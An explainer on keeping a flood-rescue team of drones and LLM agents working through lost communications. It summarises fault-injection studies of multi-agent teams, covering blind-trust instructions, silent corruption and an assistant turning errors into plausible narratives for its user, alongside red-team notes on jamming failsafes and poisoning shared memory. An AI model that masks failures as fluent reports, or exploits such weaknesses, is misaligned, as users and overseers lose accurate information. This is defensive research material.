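Agents that lose contact should carry on with work that cannot clash with what the others may be doing, and leave the rest until contact returns. The team has to decide in advance which work can continue, because agents can't ask each other after losing contact. Agents also need a way to judge whether they have lost contact, because silence alone is poor evidence of it.

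### Four ways to lose contact

In a total loss of contact, no agent can reach any other. In a partition, the agents split into groups that can communicate internally but not with each other. A one-way link is more confusing. If Drone 4 hears the coordinator but the coordinator doesn't hear Drone 4, the drone keeps following orders while the coordinator may give Drone 4's area to Drone 5. Drone 4 can discover the problem only by noticing that nobody acknowledges its sightings. With a long delay, messages arrive after the receiver has stopped waiting for them.

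Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, point out that any pattern of lost messages amounts to a temporary partition. In some cases a crashed member also amounts to a partition, because it is a group of one that nobody can reach. The command post hears nothing from Drone 4 whether the drone has crashed or is only behind a hill, so any rule based on messages must treat both cases the same way. A rule that reassigns a dead drone's area will sometimes reassign a live drone's area. Asking Drone 4 whether it is still flying doesn't help, because the question or the answer can also be lost.

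### How long to wait for a heartbeat

Most teams use heartbeats, short messages that each agent sends at regular intervals, to judge whether an agent is still running. Suppose each drone sends one every 5 seconds and the radio loses 20% of them independently. The chance of losing three in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the chance of losing five is 0.03%. Waiting for five missed heartbeats instead of three therefore reduces false alarms, but the coordinator then needs up to 25 seconds to notice a real crash, instead of 15.

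Even 0.8% leads to many false alarms when the test repeats all day. Each drone sends 720 heartbeats an hour, and a false alarm occurs whenever enough missed heartbeats follow one that arrives.

| Misses before an alarm | Time to notice a crash | Chance in one window | False alarms from eight drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 s | 0.8% | 37 an hour |
| 5 | 25 s | 0.03% | 3 every two hours |
| 8 | 40 s | 0.0003% | 1 every 85 hours |

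The coordinator can use several thresholds. After three misses it could stop giving Drone 4 new tasks, which does little harm if the drone is healthy, and reassign its area only after eight. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used drone autopilot, similarly separates detecting a loss from reacting to it. The time-out for losing a pilot's manual control must be short, because the drone keeps flying on the last known stick position until it expires. The drone then holds its position for a while before doing anything drastic, and operators can lengthen this hold on long flights so that brief gaps don't end the mission.

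This calculation fails under jamming because the losses are no longer independent. A jammer that transmits for 30 seconds in every 150 still blocks 20% of the heartbeats, but it blocks six in a row from every drone in range. A rule that raises an alarm after five consecutive misses would then produce 192 false alarms an hour. If the threshold were raised to eight, the jammer could still cause false alarms by transmitting for longer. Hills can have a similar effect, because a drone behind a ridge also misses several heartbeats in a row.

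A subtler jammer lets every fifth heartbeat through. The coordinator never misses five in a row, so it treats the drone as present while 80% of the drone's messages are lost. The coordinator should also track the share of heartbeats that arrive over several minutes. It should also check how many drones fall silent together, because one jammer is more likely than eight simultaneous crashes.

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that teams designed to tolerate random faults are vulnerable to an adversary who times disruptions to coincide with events such as handovers and replanning. They offer no experiments to support this. In the rescue team, for example, an attacker could jam the radio just as Drone 4 hands a roof over to Drone 5, and each drone may then conclude that the other is watching the roof.

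### What the CAP theorem rules out

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version, now known as the CAP theorem after the three initials. They define the terms as follows:

- *Consistency* means that all operations on the record appear to happen one at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished must return the value written or a later one.
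- *Availability* means that every request to a working member eventually gets a response.
- *Partition tolerance* means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

The theorem concerns a record that members can read and write over a network with no clocks and no limit on message delay. No algorithm can guarantee that such a record is both consistent and available in every run, including runs in which messages are lost.

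A rescue example shows how the proof works. Suppose a relay fails and splits the rescue team. The west group has the coordinator and Drones 1 to 5, and the east group has Drones 6 to 8 and Vehicle A. Vehicle B, which carries the only stretcher, is driving back from the hospital, out of range of both groups. Each group's copy of the map lists it as free. At 12:00 the west group reserves it for a woman at the school. At 12:05 the east group finds a man with a broken leg and checks whether Vehicle B is free.

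The east group has received nothing from the west, so it can't tell whether the west has reserved Vehicle B. If it must answer, it will answer "free", which is inconsistent with the west's reservation. If it declines to answer, the record is unavailable. When both groups reserve Vehicle B, it goes to whichever group reaches it first, and the other group's patient is left waiting.

Gilbert and Lynch prove the same result for agents whose clocks run at the same rate, on a network where each message either arrives within a known time or never arrives. But clocks do allow a useful compromise. An agent can wait for twice the longest message time, plus the processing time, then fall back on its own copy. With 2 seconds per message and 1 second of processing, it waits 5 seconds. It then risks giving an outdated answer only when a message has been lost. Without clocks, a record that always answers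 cannot guarantee consistency even when every message arrives, because the agents cannot tell a lost message from a late one.

People often summarise the theorem as a choice of two properties out of three. A team that relies on radio in a valley can't rule out splits, so it has to choose which of the other two properties to give up during one. It can choose differently for each kind of entry, so that both groups can record new sightings, for example, but only one may assign the stretcher.

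One way to pick that group is to require a majority, which is six of the team's eleven members. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if no member approves two conflicting assignments, two groups can't both assign Vehicle B. The west group has exactly six members, so it may assign the vehicle. The man with the broken leg has to wait even if Vehicle B is passing his door. If Drone 5 then runs out of battery, neither group has a majority and nobody can assign the stretcher. The rule also needs a fixed list of members, because otherwise an attacker can add fake members to form a majority.

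### Stop, return, continue or act alone

A cut-off agent has four broad options, and each gives a jammer something different.

| Policy | Main danger in the flood | What a jammer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A drone drains its battery; a vehicle stands in rising water | The team halts for as long as the jamming lasts |
| Return to a meeting point | The route or the meeting point may be under water | Agents leave the area the attacker cares about |
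| Continue the last plan | The plan goes out of date, and two agents may do the same job | Corrections never arrive |
| Act under authority granted in advance | Groups clash if their permissions overlap | Agents make decisions without the coordinator's information |

Rules for single drones mostly combine stopping and returning. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator, counts a drone as having lost link when either of its links fails. Some drones then set their transponders to code 7400 and fly a pre-programmed profile. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reports that the UK is adopting the same code, which tells controllers that no human is in control. The FAA's order for controllers, also titled *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, calls for a lost-link plan to include at least a route, places to circle, altitudes, communications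 procedures and points at which to end the flight if recovery is not feasible.

The FAA proposed US rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The proposal would require operators to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for lost links, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. A pre-programmed route makes a drone predictable to other aircraft but doesn't determine who takes over its task.

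Red teams should also test the failsafe settings on real drones. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual from the manufacturer DeltaQuad, gives a default of 60 seconds without a link before the drone returns. An attacker who jams for slightly longer can turn a whole fleet around. PX4 lets operators choose whether a drone that loses its link holds, returns, lands or stops its motors, and they can set it to ignore the loss in selected flight modes. If several failsafes trigger at once, PX4 takes the most severe action. For example, a drone set to return when it loses its link and to land when its battery is nearly empty will land in the water if both happen over the river.

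Another PX4 safeguard sends the vehicle home while the battery can still cover the distance. It never triggers if the autopilot has no estimate of the remaining flight time, and the pilot gets no warning that the safeguard is inactive.

### How much time meetings cost

*Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2026) compared three ways for exploring robots to stay in contact. Three simulated robots that could communicate only in line of sight explored a maze, two versions of a tunnel network and an urban neighbourhood of 600 by 500 metres. Each environment had 20 starting positions, and a trial ended once each robot's map covered at least 99% of the open space.

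In the first strategy, the robots met at fixed intervals at a place they had chosen at the previous meeting. In the second, they shared maps only when they met by chance. The third, MACE, schedules opportunities to communicate but lets a robot skip them. Before each one, the robot works out whether it can reach a suitable place in time and which unexplored areas it could visit on the way. If it can't find a workable route, it keeps exploring. After many missed opportunities, a meeting becomes compulsory.

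MACE had the shortest average time on every map and finished up to 23% sooner than the other strategies. Compared with chance meetings alone, it cut the time by only 3.1% in the maze and 1.9% in the original tunnels, where a small map or narrow passages brought robots together anyway. It cut the time by 10.3% in the tunnels with extra connections and 8.9% in the neighbourhood. Its advantage over chance meetings grew in the worst quarter of trials, because robots that went a long time without contact explored the same places twice. Fixed meetings kept the robots' maps more alike for much of a trial, but the team as a whole had explored less.

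The rescue team could also make detours only when they are short, but the percentages may not apply to it. The simulated robots always knew their exact positions and mapped without errors, and no adversary jammed their communications or waited for them at the meeting place. A drone with a new sighting also has a stronger reason to make a detour than one that has only found more empty road.

Agents that are granted authority in advance can do more between meetings than follow an old plan. For example, Vehicle A may collect anyone it finds on the east bank until 13:00, but it may not cross the bridge. Such permissions prevent clashes only if they don't overlap, but keeping them separate can leave Vehicle A idle on the east bank while people wait on the west.

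### Leases and stored messages

A lease is a permission that expires. Suppose the coordinator assigns a roof to Vehicle A for ten minutes, and the vehicle must renew the lease before the time runs out. If the coordinator hears nothing, it waits for the lease to end and sends Vehicle B. Vehicle A counts the ten minutes from when it asked, and the coordinator counts from when it granted the request, which is later. Vehicle A's lease therefore always ends first, as long as the two clocks run at the same rate, even if they show different times. If their rates may differ by 1%, the coordinator should wait another six seconds.

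A long lease on a rescue task leaves people waiting if the vehicle holding it has crashed. A short lease forces a healthy vehicle to give up its task after a brief loss of contact, so an attacker can take tasks away from vehicles by jamming their renewals. A rescue may also be under way when the lease expires. If vehicle A has one person aboard and another on the ladder, it should finish. The lease should therefore control who may start a rescue, and the coordinator has to allow for one already under way.

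Moving agents can also carry messages between groups, which is called store-and-forward. Drone 2 saves a sighting and delivers it when it comes within range of the command post. Delay is usually a bigger problem than capacity. A drone that carries a gigabyte of video for 3 kilometres at 10 metres per second delivers an average of 27 megabits a second, but the first picture takes five minutes to arrive.

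*BodyGuards* (2026) and *FlyKites* (2025) organise such deliveries in a ring. Each robot meets only its two neighbours, at agreed places and times, and robots return to the operator when necessary. In a ring of eight drones, a message from Drone 4 takes four meetings to reach Drone 8. If the meetings are ten minutes apart, Drone 8 receives the message half an hour after the first meeting.

Drone 4 should keep its own copy of the message until the command post acknowledges receiving it, since Drone 2 may crash on the way. Giving another copy to Drone 3 improves the chance of delivery but produces duplicates, which the command post can recognise only if it stores message keys for longer than the slowest copy takes to arrive. Each message also needs an expiry time based on its purpose. An order to use a certain road may be dangerous after ten minutes, while a report of people on a roof remains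 important until somebody checks it. An attacker can fill a carrier's memory with false sightings, so the carrier needs to limit how much it stores from each sender.

### Records that merge cleanly into a bad plan

When two groups have both changed their copies of the map, the copies have to be combined. Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) are formats designed so that all copies end up the same, whatever order the changes arrive in. The simplest example is a set of sightings, where merging two copies means keeping every sighting that appears in either. To count rescued people, each vehicle can keep its own total. Merging keeps the highest total recorded for each vehicle, so merging the same copy again doesn't change the count. If Vehicle A has rescued three people and Vehicle B two, adding their totals gives five.

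If the east group deletes an incident and the west group still lists it, merging the two maps by keeping every entry will restore it, so the map must also record the deletion. Zaichyk (2026) adds in *Semantic Fusion* that CRDTs assume reliable delivery of every operation. A team can relax this requirement by sending the whole record instead of individual changes, but the messages will be larger.

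Identical copies can still contain a bad plan. Suppose a shelter has 40 free places when the team splits, and the east and west groups each book 30. The bookings are separate entries, so they merge without a conflict, and 60 people set out for 40 places. The team could give each group 20 places in advance to prevent overbooking, but the west group would have to turn away ten of its 30 people even if the east group sent nobody. It could instead check the total after merging and redirect people, which is hard if they are already on the road.

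A rule that keeps only the newest entry can do worse. If both groups reserve Vehicle B, the later reservation overwrites the earlier one without raising an error, and the woman at the school is no longer on anyone's list.

The robots in the study by Rossano and colleagues merge maps by giving priority to occupied cells, so a cell that one robot marks as free and another marks as occupied becomes occupied. This rule is sensible when the maps have no errors and the walls don't move. In the flood, the map would keep showing a road as blocked by a tree that a crew had already cleared. One attacker's false report of a wall would also override correct reports of open space from any number of drones.

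### When contact returns

Suppose the relay comes back at 12:40. The agents now exchange 40 minutes of stored messages, and some of these are more dangerous than silence was. (The burst of traffic can itself cause trouble, which a later section takes up.)

The first risk is that an agent acts on an outdated order. At 12:01 the coordinator told Vehicle A to fetch a family from the mill, and Drone 3 stored the order. Drone 7 has since seen the family leave on foot. If Vehicle A obeys the order at 12:41, it will drive into deeper water to fetch people who have already left. An expiry time on the order would prevent this, and so would a rule that agents confirm any stored order with the coordinator before acting on it. The shared record needs similar protection against outdated changes.

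Some tasks now have two owners. If Vehicles A and B are both heading for the same roof and each gives way when it sees the other, no vehicle will reach the people there. One vehicle should keep the task until the other acknowledges that it has taken over. The choice of vehicle should depend on which is closer or already has someone aboard, and both vehicles need the same information to make the same choice.

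Old observations can also look new when they arrive late. Drone 6 saw a dry road at 12:05, and Drone 2 saw the same road under water at 12:30. If Drone 6's report arrives at 12:41 and the map dates reports by arrival time, the map will show the road as open again.

Gilbert and Lynch describe a scheme for restoring consistency in which a central member numbers each change as it arrives and resends it until every other member has acknowledged it. If the team used this scheme for observations, it would make the same mistake, because everyone would agree on the last report to arrive, which here is the older report of a dry road. The team should record the time of observation separately from the time of receipt, and the observer should sign the time of observation. This depends on the accuracy of the drones' clocks, and a compromised drone can still sign a false time.

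The same scheme guarantees up-to-date answers only after the network has gone longer than a chosen time t without losing a message. If t is 30 seconds, a jammer can keep the guarantee from ever taking effect by destroying one message in every 30-second period, although many changes will still get through.

The rescue team could handle reconnection in a fixed order. The coordinator pauses new assignments and collects each group's list of task owners before it accepts the stored observations. It then discards expired orders, looks for tasks with two owners and checks limits such as shelter capacity. Vehicles finish rescues already under way. The pause should be short because it delays rescues that have not yet been assigned. If the link keeps failing and returning, the team could spend much of its time paused. The coordinator can avoid this by starting this process only after the link has held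 for a minute, but it should accept urgent sightings at once.

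## What happens to language-model teams when messages are lost, altered or repeated?

A team of LLM agents usually fails when it loses information that no agent can obtain again. The team often recovers if the information can still arrive by another route or an agent can fetch it again. Repeated messages can also ruin a task, but ordinary software can remove the duplicates before they reach a model. Most of the evidence comes from two fault-injection studies. Zhou and colleagues damaged the messages between agents, while Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, mostly damaged the agents' instructions and outputs.

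### Faults at three points in the work

*When Messages Go Wrong*, which Zhou and colleagues released in October 2026, covers more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. The agents shopped online, used a website's administration pages, answered questions about a forum, repaired software and did simulated office work.

The teams were a chain (planner, worker, verifier, deciding agent), a hierarchy of one supervisor and one worker, and a "flat" team, which was the chain plus a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent. Each arrangement ran on three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

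The researchers' software interfered with three kinds of message. A request tells an agent to do something, an observation returns a result from a tool or website, and an evidence handoff passes the worker's findings to whoever checks them or makes the decision. In the rescue team, the order to inspect a roof is a request, the picture from Drone 4's camera is an observation, and the drone's report to the command post is an evidence handoff.

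The main experiment ran every combination of task, arrangement and model three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 18,900 runs. One condition had no fault, and in another, a request was lost. In the other five, the software dropped the evidence handoff, delayed it past its deadline, removed part of it, changed its meaning or replaced it with an old message.

The faults took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those failed. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of its faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy. The 80.2% is the average failure rate of the three arrangements, so it mostly reflects the chain and the hierarchy. It also includes tasks that the team would have failed without the faults. The gap between the flat team and the other two remains when counting only tasks whose matched run without faults succeeded. On those tasks, the chain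 and the hierarchy failed 96.5% to 97.2% of the time, and the flat team failed 36.8% to 61.6% of the time, depending on the model.

In another 3,600 runs, the researchers disturbed the network itself to see what reached the agents. They recorded no symptom in 36.0% of these runs. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept altered content, probably because network software checks packets for damage and discards the bad ones. Duplicated packets didn't produce duplicated messages, although retries by the sender did. An altered message is therefore more likely to come from faulty agent software or an attacker than from a poor radio link.

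### Failures that raise no alarm

Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The share depended heavily on the type of fault.

| Fault | Share of its failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning of the evidence changed | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

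An agent waiting for a message can notice that it hasn't come, but if a message arrives with a line missing and still reads normally, nothing prompts the agent to ask for that line.

The flat team's second route prevented many failures but hardly any silent ones. In comparable runs with complete records, the chain failed 946 times per 1,000 runs, 176 of them silently, while the flat team failed 321 times per 1,000, 166 of them silently. An owner who added a second route and then counted alarms would overestimate the improvement.

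Truncated replies from the language model itself cause similar trouble. AgentChaos, a tool that damages the replies agents receive from their language model, can cut a reply to 30% of its length. According to its developers, truncation did more harm than server errors or time-outs, and automatic diagnosis identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time. Agents often retried after a server error, but treated a truncated reply as complete.

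Single agents also miss silent faults in their tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in about 91% of runs with an obvious fault, such as a time-out, but in only 58.8% of runs with silently corrupted data. They did the same in 26.8% of runs in which the tool had worked, so even the 58.8% overstates how well they detect corrupted data.

A language model can make a silent failure harder to find by turning the error into fluent, plausible text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and, in some incidents, delivered such text to its user. The system had 4,286 unit tests and a separate set of 827 automated checks. A review of 15 incidents found that the checks had prevented none of them. The study has one author and covers one system, so it shows that such failures happen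 in real use but not how common they are.

### Why a second route helps only after the evidence exists

The flat team's direct line from worker to coordinator can carry only what the worker has found. If Drone 4 never receives the order to inspect a roof, it has nothing to send by either route. If a camera picture is lost before the drone's software reads it, both routes carry the same incomplete report. But if the report is lost on its way to the verifier, the copy on the direct line can still reach the coordinator.

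When the evidence handoff was lost, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other two arrangements. When the handoff arrived with a changed meaning, the advantage was 41 to 42 points. The advantage was never more than 0.7 points when requests were lost or when observations were lost or altered.

A team can also recover by checking again. The table shows success rates with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the website-administration tasks that the team completed when there was no fault.

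| Arrangement | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchy | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker looks at one page after another, so a later page may supply information lost from an earlier message. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of the chain and the hierarchy in which an observation was lost. In 82 runs, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of these succeeded. All 28 runs in which it received no other table failed. The worker has stopped looking at pages by the time of the evidence handoff, so a loss there made the run fail unless a second copy existed.

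The agents had no such second chance in the forum, software and office tasks, where every run that lost a request or observation failed, whatever the arrangement. A drone team could therefore cope well with lost messages while it circles a neighbourhood, but badly once it has flown home and sent its only summary.

### How much of the advantage was built in

Zhou and colleagues copied the worker's evidence onto the direct line before their software introduced the fault. In the main experiment, the flat team's deciding agent therefore had an intact copy whenever a fault affected the evidence handoff. When the handoff copy went missing, the experiment mainly tested whether the agent would use the direct copy. The chain's failure was just as predictable, because a model can't pass on evidence it never receives.

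The altered messages are a harder test because the deciding agent receives two conflicting versions and has to pick one. The smaller advantage of 41 to 42 points shows that it often picked the wrong one, or that the verifier's opinion outweighed the intact copy.

The choice of faults also favoured the flat team. Five of the main experiment's six faults affected the evidence handoff, where the extra line helps. If most of the faults had been lost requests, the three arrangements would have scored about the same. The figures of 53.0% and 3.3% therefore apply only to this mix of faults.

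Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had to separate a similar built-in effect from the agents' own behaviour. Their agents played a game in which everyone gains if enough players cooperate. Software reversed some of the choices, both in the public record and in the moves that counted. The agents became less willing to cooperate as the interference increased, but most of the fall in success came directly from the reversed moves.

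Some runs in *When Messages Go Wrong* counted as failures even though the team answered correctly. In one forum run, the software removed three required pieces of evidence from a message. The verifier accepted the incomplete message, and the team gave the expected answer. The run failed because the rules for some tasks also required the evidence behind the answer to arrive.

This rule is reasonable for a rescue team, since a coordinator that sends a vehicle to the right roof without knowing why is right only by luck. But it makes the failure rates higher than the rates of wrong answers. It may also explain an odd result in the software repairs. The flat team failed only 3.1% of those runs when the meaning of the evidence changed, but failed every run when part of the evidence was missing, even though the direct line still carried all of it. Either the deciding agent relied on the verifier's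 incomplete version, or the scoring rejected the runs because the verifier had accepted that version.

No single fault was the worst in every setting. On the shopping tasks, changing the meaning of messages made the flat team fail 99.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% when evidence was missing. A tester who tried only one of these faults on one kind of task could misjudge which does more harm.

### What protection recovered

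Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in another 1,098 runs. One protects actions by resending lost requests and ignoring duplicates. The other checks that the required evidence is present and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

The two kinds of protection fixed different failures. Of 106 failures without protection, action protection alone fixed 72 and evidence protection alone fixed the other 34. Action protection raised success from 0% to 100% when a message went missing or arrived twice. Evidence protection raised it from 55.6% to 100% when part of the evidence was missing, and from 50.0% to 100% when the evidence carried the wrong identity. On the harder forum tasks, evidence protection raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when parts were missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when the meaning was changed. The team also scored 77.8% without any fault, so protection could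 not have been expected to raise success further.

Evidence protection gets the information from a source the fault has not reached. Suppose a faulty relay, Drone 2, has changed the position in Drone 4's report. Forwarding the changed report again repeats the error, but Drone 5 can fly over and take a new reading. If Drone 5 also reports through Drone 2, the new reading may arrive with the wrong position too.

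The researchers tested this limit by gradually increasing the number of paths the fault reached. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, first without protection and then with both kinds.

| What the fault reached | Chain | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and the messages sent to repair it | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path that carried evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

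Eighteen runs is a small sample, but results of 0 and 18 are unlikely to be due to chance. They also show why two routes on a diagram may in effect be only one. If both end at the same antenna on the command post's roof, a nearby jammer or a broken cable can block both. A red team should look for such shared points before attacking each route separately.

Fetching the evidence again even when nothing was wrong added two web requests per run. Fetching it again only after a failed check avoided these and cut the total number of requests by 15.4% in the chain and 13.3% in the flat team.

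Success at the end of a task can hide errors made along the way. In one test, the flat team completed every faulted run without evidence protection, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs. Adding the protection removed these errors without changing the success rate. Such errors would still matter in a rescue, because another task might use the same record with no second copy to correct it.

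A check also has to be able to stop the bad result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools sometimes returned a wrong count without an error. When a consistency check attached a plain warning to a suspect count, the agents still reported that count 64.4% of the time. Another design gave control of suspect results to the code that runs the tools. With faults in a quarter of cases, this agent answered 67% of its tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, whereas an agent with no guard got about 24.6% wrong. Somebody has to handle the unanswered third of the tasks another way.

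### What happens when an agent must trust another

In a February 2026 study, Jia and colleagues injected 15 types of fault. Eight arise inside one agent, such as an unworkable plan, a lost memory or an invented fact. Seven arise between agents: confused roles, an instruction to trust another agent blindly, contradictory task instructions, vague task instructions, and three faults in message traffic.

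The tests covered three systems, each run with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs by passing the work along a line of specialised agents. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send an answer back for correction. Camel pairs two agents that negotiate, in this case to shop on a simulated website.

The robustness score is the share of originally successful tasks that a system still completes with the fault:

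robustness score = tasks completed with the fault / tasks completed without it

Without a fault, Table-Critic with GPT-5 correctly answered 348 of 400 questions (87%). If it correctly answers 174 of those 348 with a fault, its score is 50%. The score makes systems with different abilities easier to compare, but each task ran only once per condition, so a task that fails by chance in the run with a fault is counted as damage from the fault. This matters most for Camel, which completed 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5 without a fault. Some of the tasks it completed might have failed on a second attempt under the same conditions.

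Blind trust was the most damaging fault. In Table-Critic, the software rewrote the judge's instructions to make it accept another agent's work without checking, then put errors into that work. MetaGPT and Camel both scored 0% under the same kind of fault. Table-Critic scored 6.3% with GPT-5 (about 22 of 348 questions) and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 (about 221 of 313).

DeepSeek-V3 did better because its judge often disobeyed the instruction and challenged the errors, while GPT-5 followed it and let them through. This doesn't make the weaker model safer in general, since an agent that ignores a bad order may also ignore a good one, such as an order to keep off a weakened bridge. GPT-5 did better where the team needed good reasoning. In MetaGPT, it scored 45.3% with invented facts, compared with 23.3% for DeepSeek-V3, and 55.9% with unworkable plans, compared with 43.8%. Both models are now old,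 and newer ones may handle a corrupted instruction differently.

Jia and colleagues recommend that agents pause or raise a flag when instructions contradict each other or the evidence. That still leaves the decision to a model whose instructions an attacker may have changed. The rescue team could instead use ordinary software to block the dispatch of a vehicle until a drone picture is on file, regardless of the coordinator's instructions about trusting callers. This rule would prevent the team from sending a vehicle in response to a false report it hadn't checked, but it would also delay the response to a true report when no drone can fly.

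### Why repeats looked harmless in one study

*MAS-FIRE* found that faults in message traffic were the mildest type, and MetaGPT kept over 93% of its successes under them. Zhou and colleagues found that most of their message faults ended in failure. The results are compatible because the two studies tested different faults against different defences.

Jia and colleagues repeated messages, sent them back to their senders or delivered them to unrelated agents, but never changed their content. They injected these faults only into MetaGPT, because the other two systems had no suitable communication module. MetaGPT's code already discards duplicates and gives each agent only the messages relevant to its role, and this filter handled the fault every time. The 93% therefore measures how well the filter works. It provides little evidence about a team without one, or about a message storm in which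 replies keep triggering more replies.

In the protection experiments from *When Messages Go Wrong*, unprotected teams failed every run in which a message arrived twice, but the same teams succeeded every time once software removed the duplicates.

*MAS-FIRE* did remove information in some tests, but classed this as a planning or memory fault. In those tests, Camel's score fell to about 67%, while MetaGPT's stayed above 90% because its agents could look up what was missing in a shared pool of past messages. The pool served the same purpose as the flat team's direct line, but an attacker who could write to it could mislead every agent that used it.

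### Better models or better structure?

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first released in August 2024) compared team structures by making one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for its two ways of introducing errors.

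Hierarchies did best in the earlier study, but the hierarchy in *When Messages Go Wrong* did as badly as the chain. In the earlier study, several agents worked on the same part of the task and a higher agent compared their answers, while the supervisor in the later one relied on a single worker and had nothing to compare. The benefit seems to come from having another version of the answer, however the team is organized.

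In the earlier study, one faulty agent cut the success rate of a linear team that wrote programs from 76.2% to 43.3%. Letting the agents challenge each other and adding an inspector to correct messages raised it back to 75.0%. But in all six systems, a false comment that a bug had been fixed could lead agents to accept the faulty code.

Zhou and colleagues compared changing the model with changing to the flat arrangement on 1,408 sets of matched faulted runs. Changing the model fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while changing the arrangement fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the flat arrangement because it also supplied an intact copy of the evidence, which changing the model did not. The choice of model mattered more once the evidence was available. In the flat team, the loss on tasks that had succeeded in a clean run ranged from 36.8% to 61.6%, depending on the model.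 All three models were cheaper or smaller than the strongest available, so a frontier model might notice more of the altered messages.

Tests of other faults also indicate that a team's structure matters, though less firmly than some of the researchers suggest. In tests with AgentChaos, a pipeline that writes programs lost 46 to 49 percentage points of accuracy on one coding test, whichever of four models it used. Three other designs lost 15 to 24 points. The developers say that the designs ranked in the same order with all four models, but in their own figures only the pipeline kept the same place, which was last. For example, a debate between agents came third with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and first with GPT-5.2. The systems also differed in more than their structure, so another feature of the pipeline may have contributed to its losses.

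*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger model didn't help single agents cope with faulty tools. The researchers compared two models from one family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one. The software around the model seemed to matter more, although the researchers call that evidence only suggestive.

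Agents in a well-structured team can still fail to use the information they receive. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which agents exchanged the right information but often failed to combine it into a correct answer. For the rescue team, a second route from the drones to the coordinator is a sensible first investment, because no model can act on a report it never receives. A better model is worth paying for when the two routes deliver different positions for the same roof.

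## Who should be allowed to change the shared record?

Each agent should be allowed to change only the entries that its current task requires, and software that the agent cannot alter should enforce that limit. A false entry in the shared record can mislead every agent that reads it, including agents that join hours later, whereas a false message misleads only its recipients.

Scope-gated writes enforce such limits on area, fields, task and time. Most engineers would call this a form of access control, and "scope-gated writes" is a descriptive name rather than an established term. The approach combines two ideas. Least privilege, a principle from the 1970s, means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its job. Capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s, gives a program an unforgeable permission to use one particular thing in one particular way. Drone 4's permission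 might be "mark cells in sector 4 as dry or flooded, for search task 17, until 14:00".

Few systems built on language models work this way yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that only a handful of systems enforce rules, at the time of writing, about who may write to memory and where the information comes from.

### One write, step by step

Suppose Drone 4 holds that permission and sees water across the river road. It may mark the cells as flooded, but only the coordinator may close the road, because a closure affects every vehicle. The gate handles each write from Drone 4 in six steps.

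1. *Sender.* The gate checks the signature against Drone 4's key.
2. *Area.* It checks that the cell lies in sector 4. The position of the drone doesn't matter here, because its camera can see past the edge of the sector.
3. *Field.* It checks that Drone 4 may change this kind of entry.
4. *Task and time.* It checks that Drone 4 still has task 17 and that the permission has not expired.
5. *Version.* It checks that the entry has not changed since Drone 4 last read it.
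6. *Result.* It accepts, quarantines or rejects the write, and logs who sent it, when, under which permission and on what evidence.

| Write from Drone 4 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a cell in sector 4 as flooded | Accept | Every check passes |
| Marks a cell just inside sector 5 as flooded | Quarantine | The drone may have seen it, but the sector belongs to Drone 5 |
| Closes the river road | Reject | Drone 4 has no permission for this field |
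| Marks a cell that Drone 5 has updated in the meantime | Reject | Drone 4 must read the new entry and try again |

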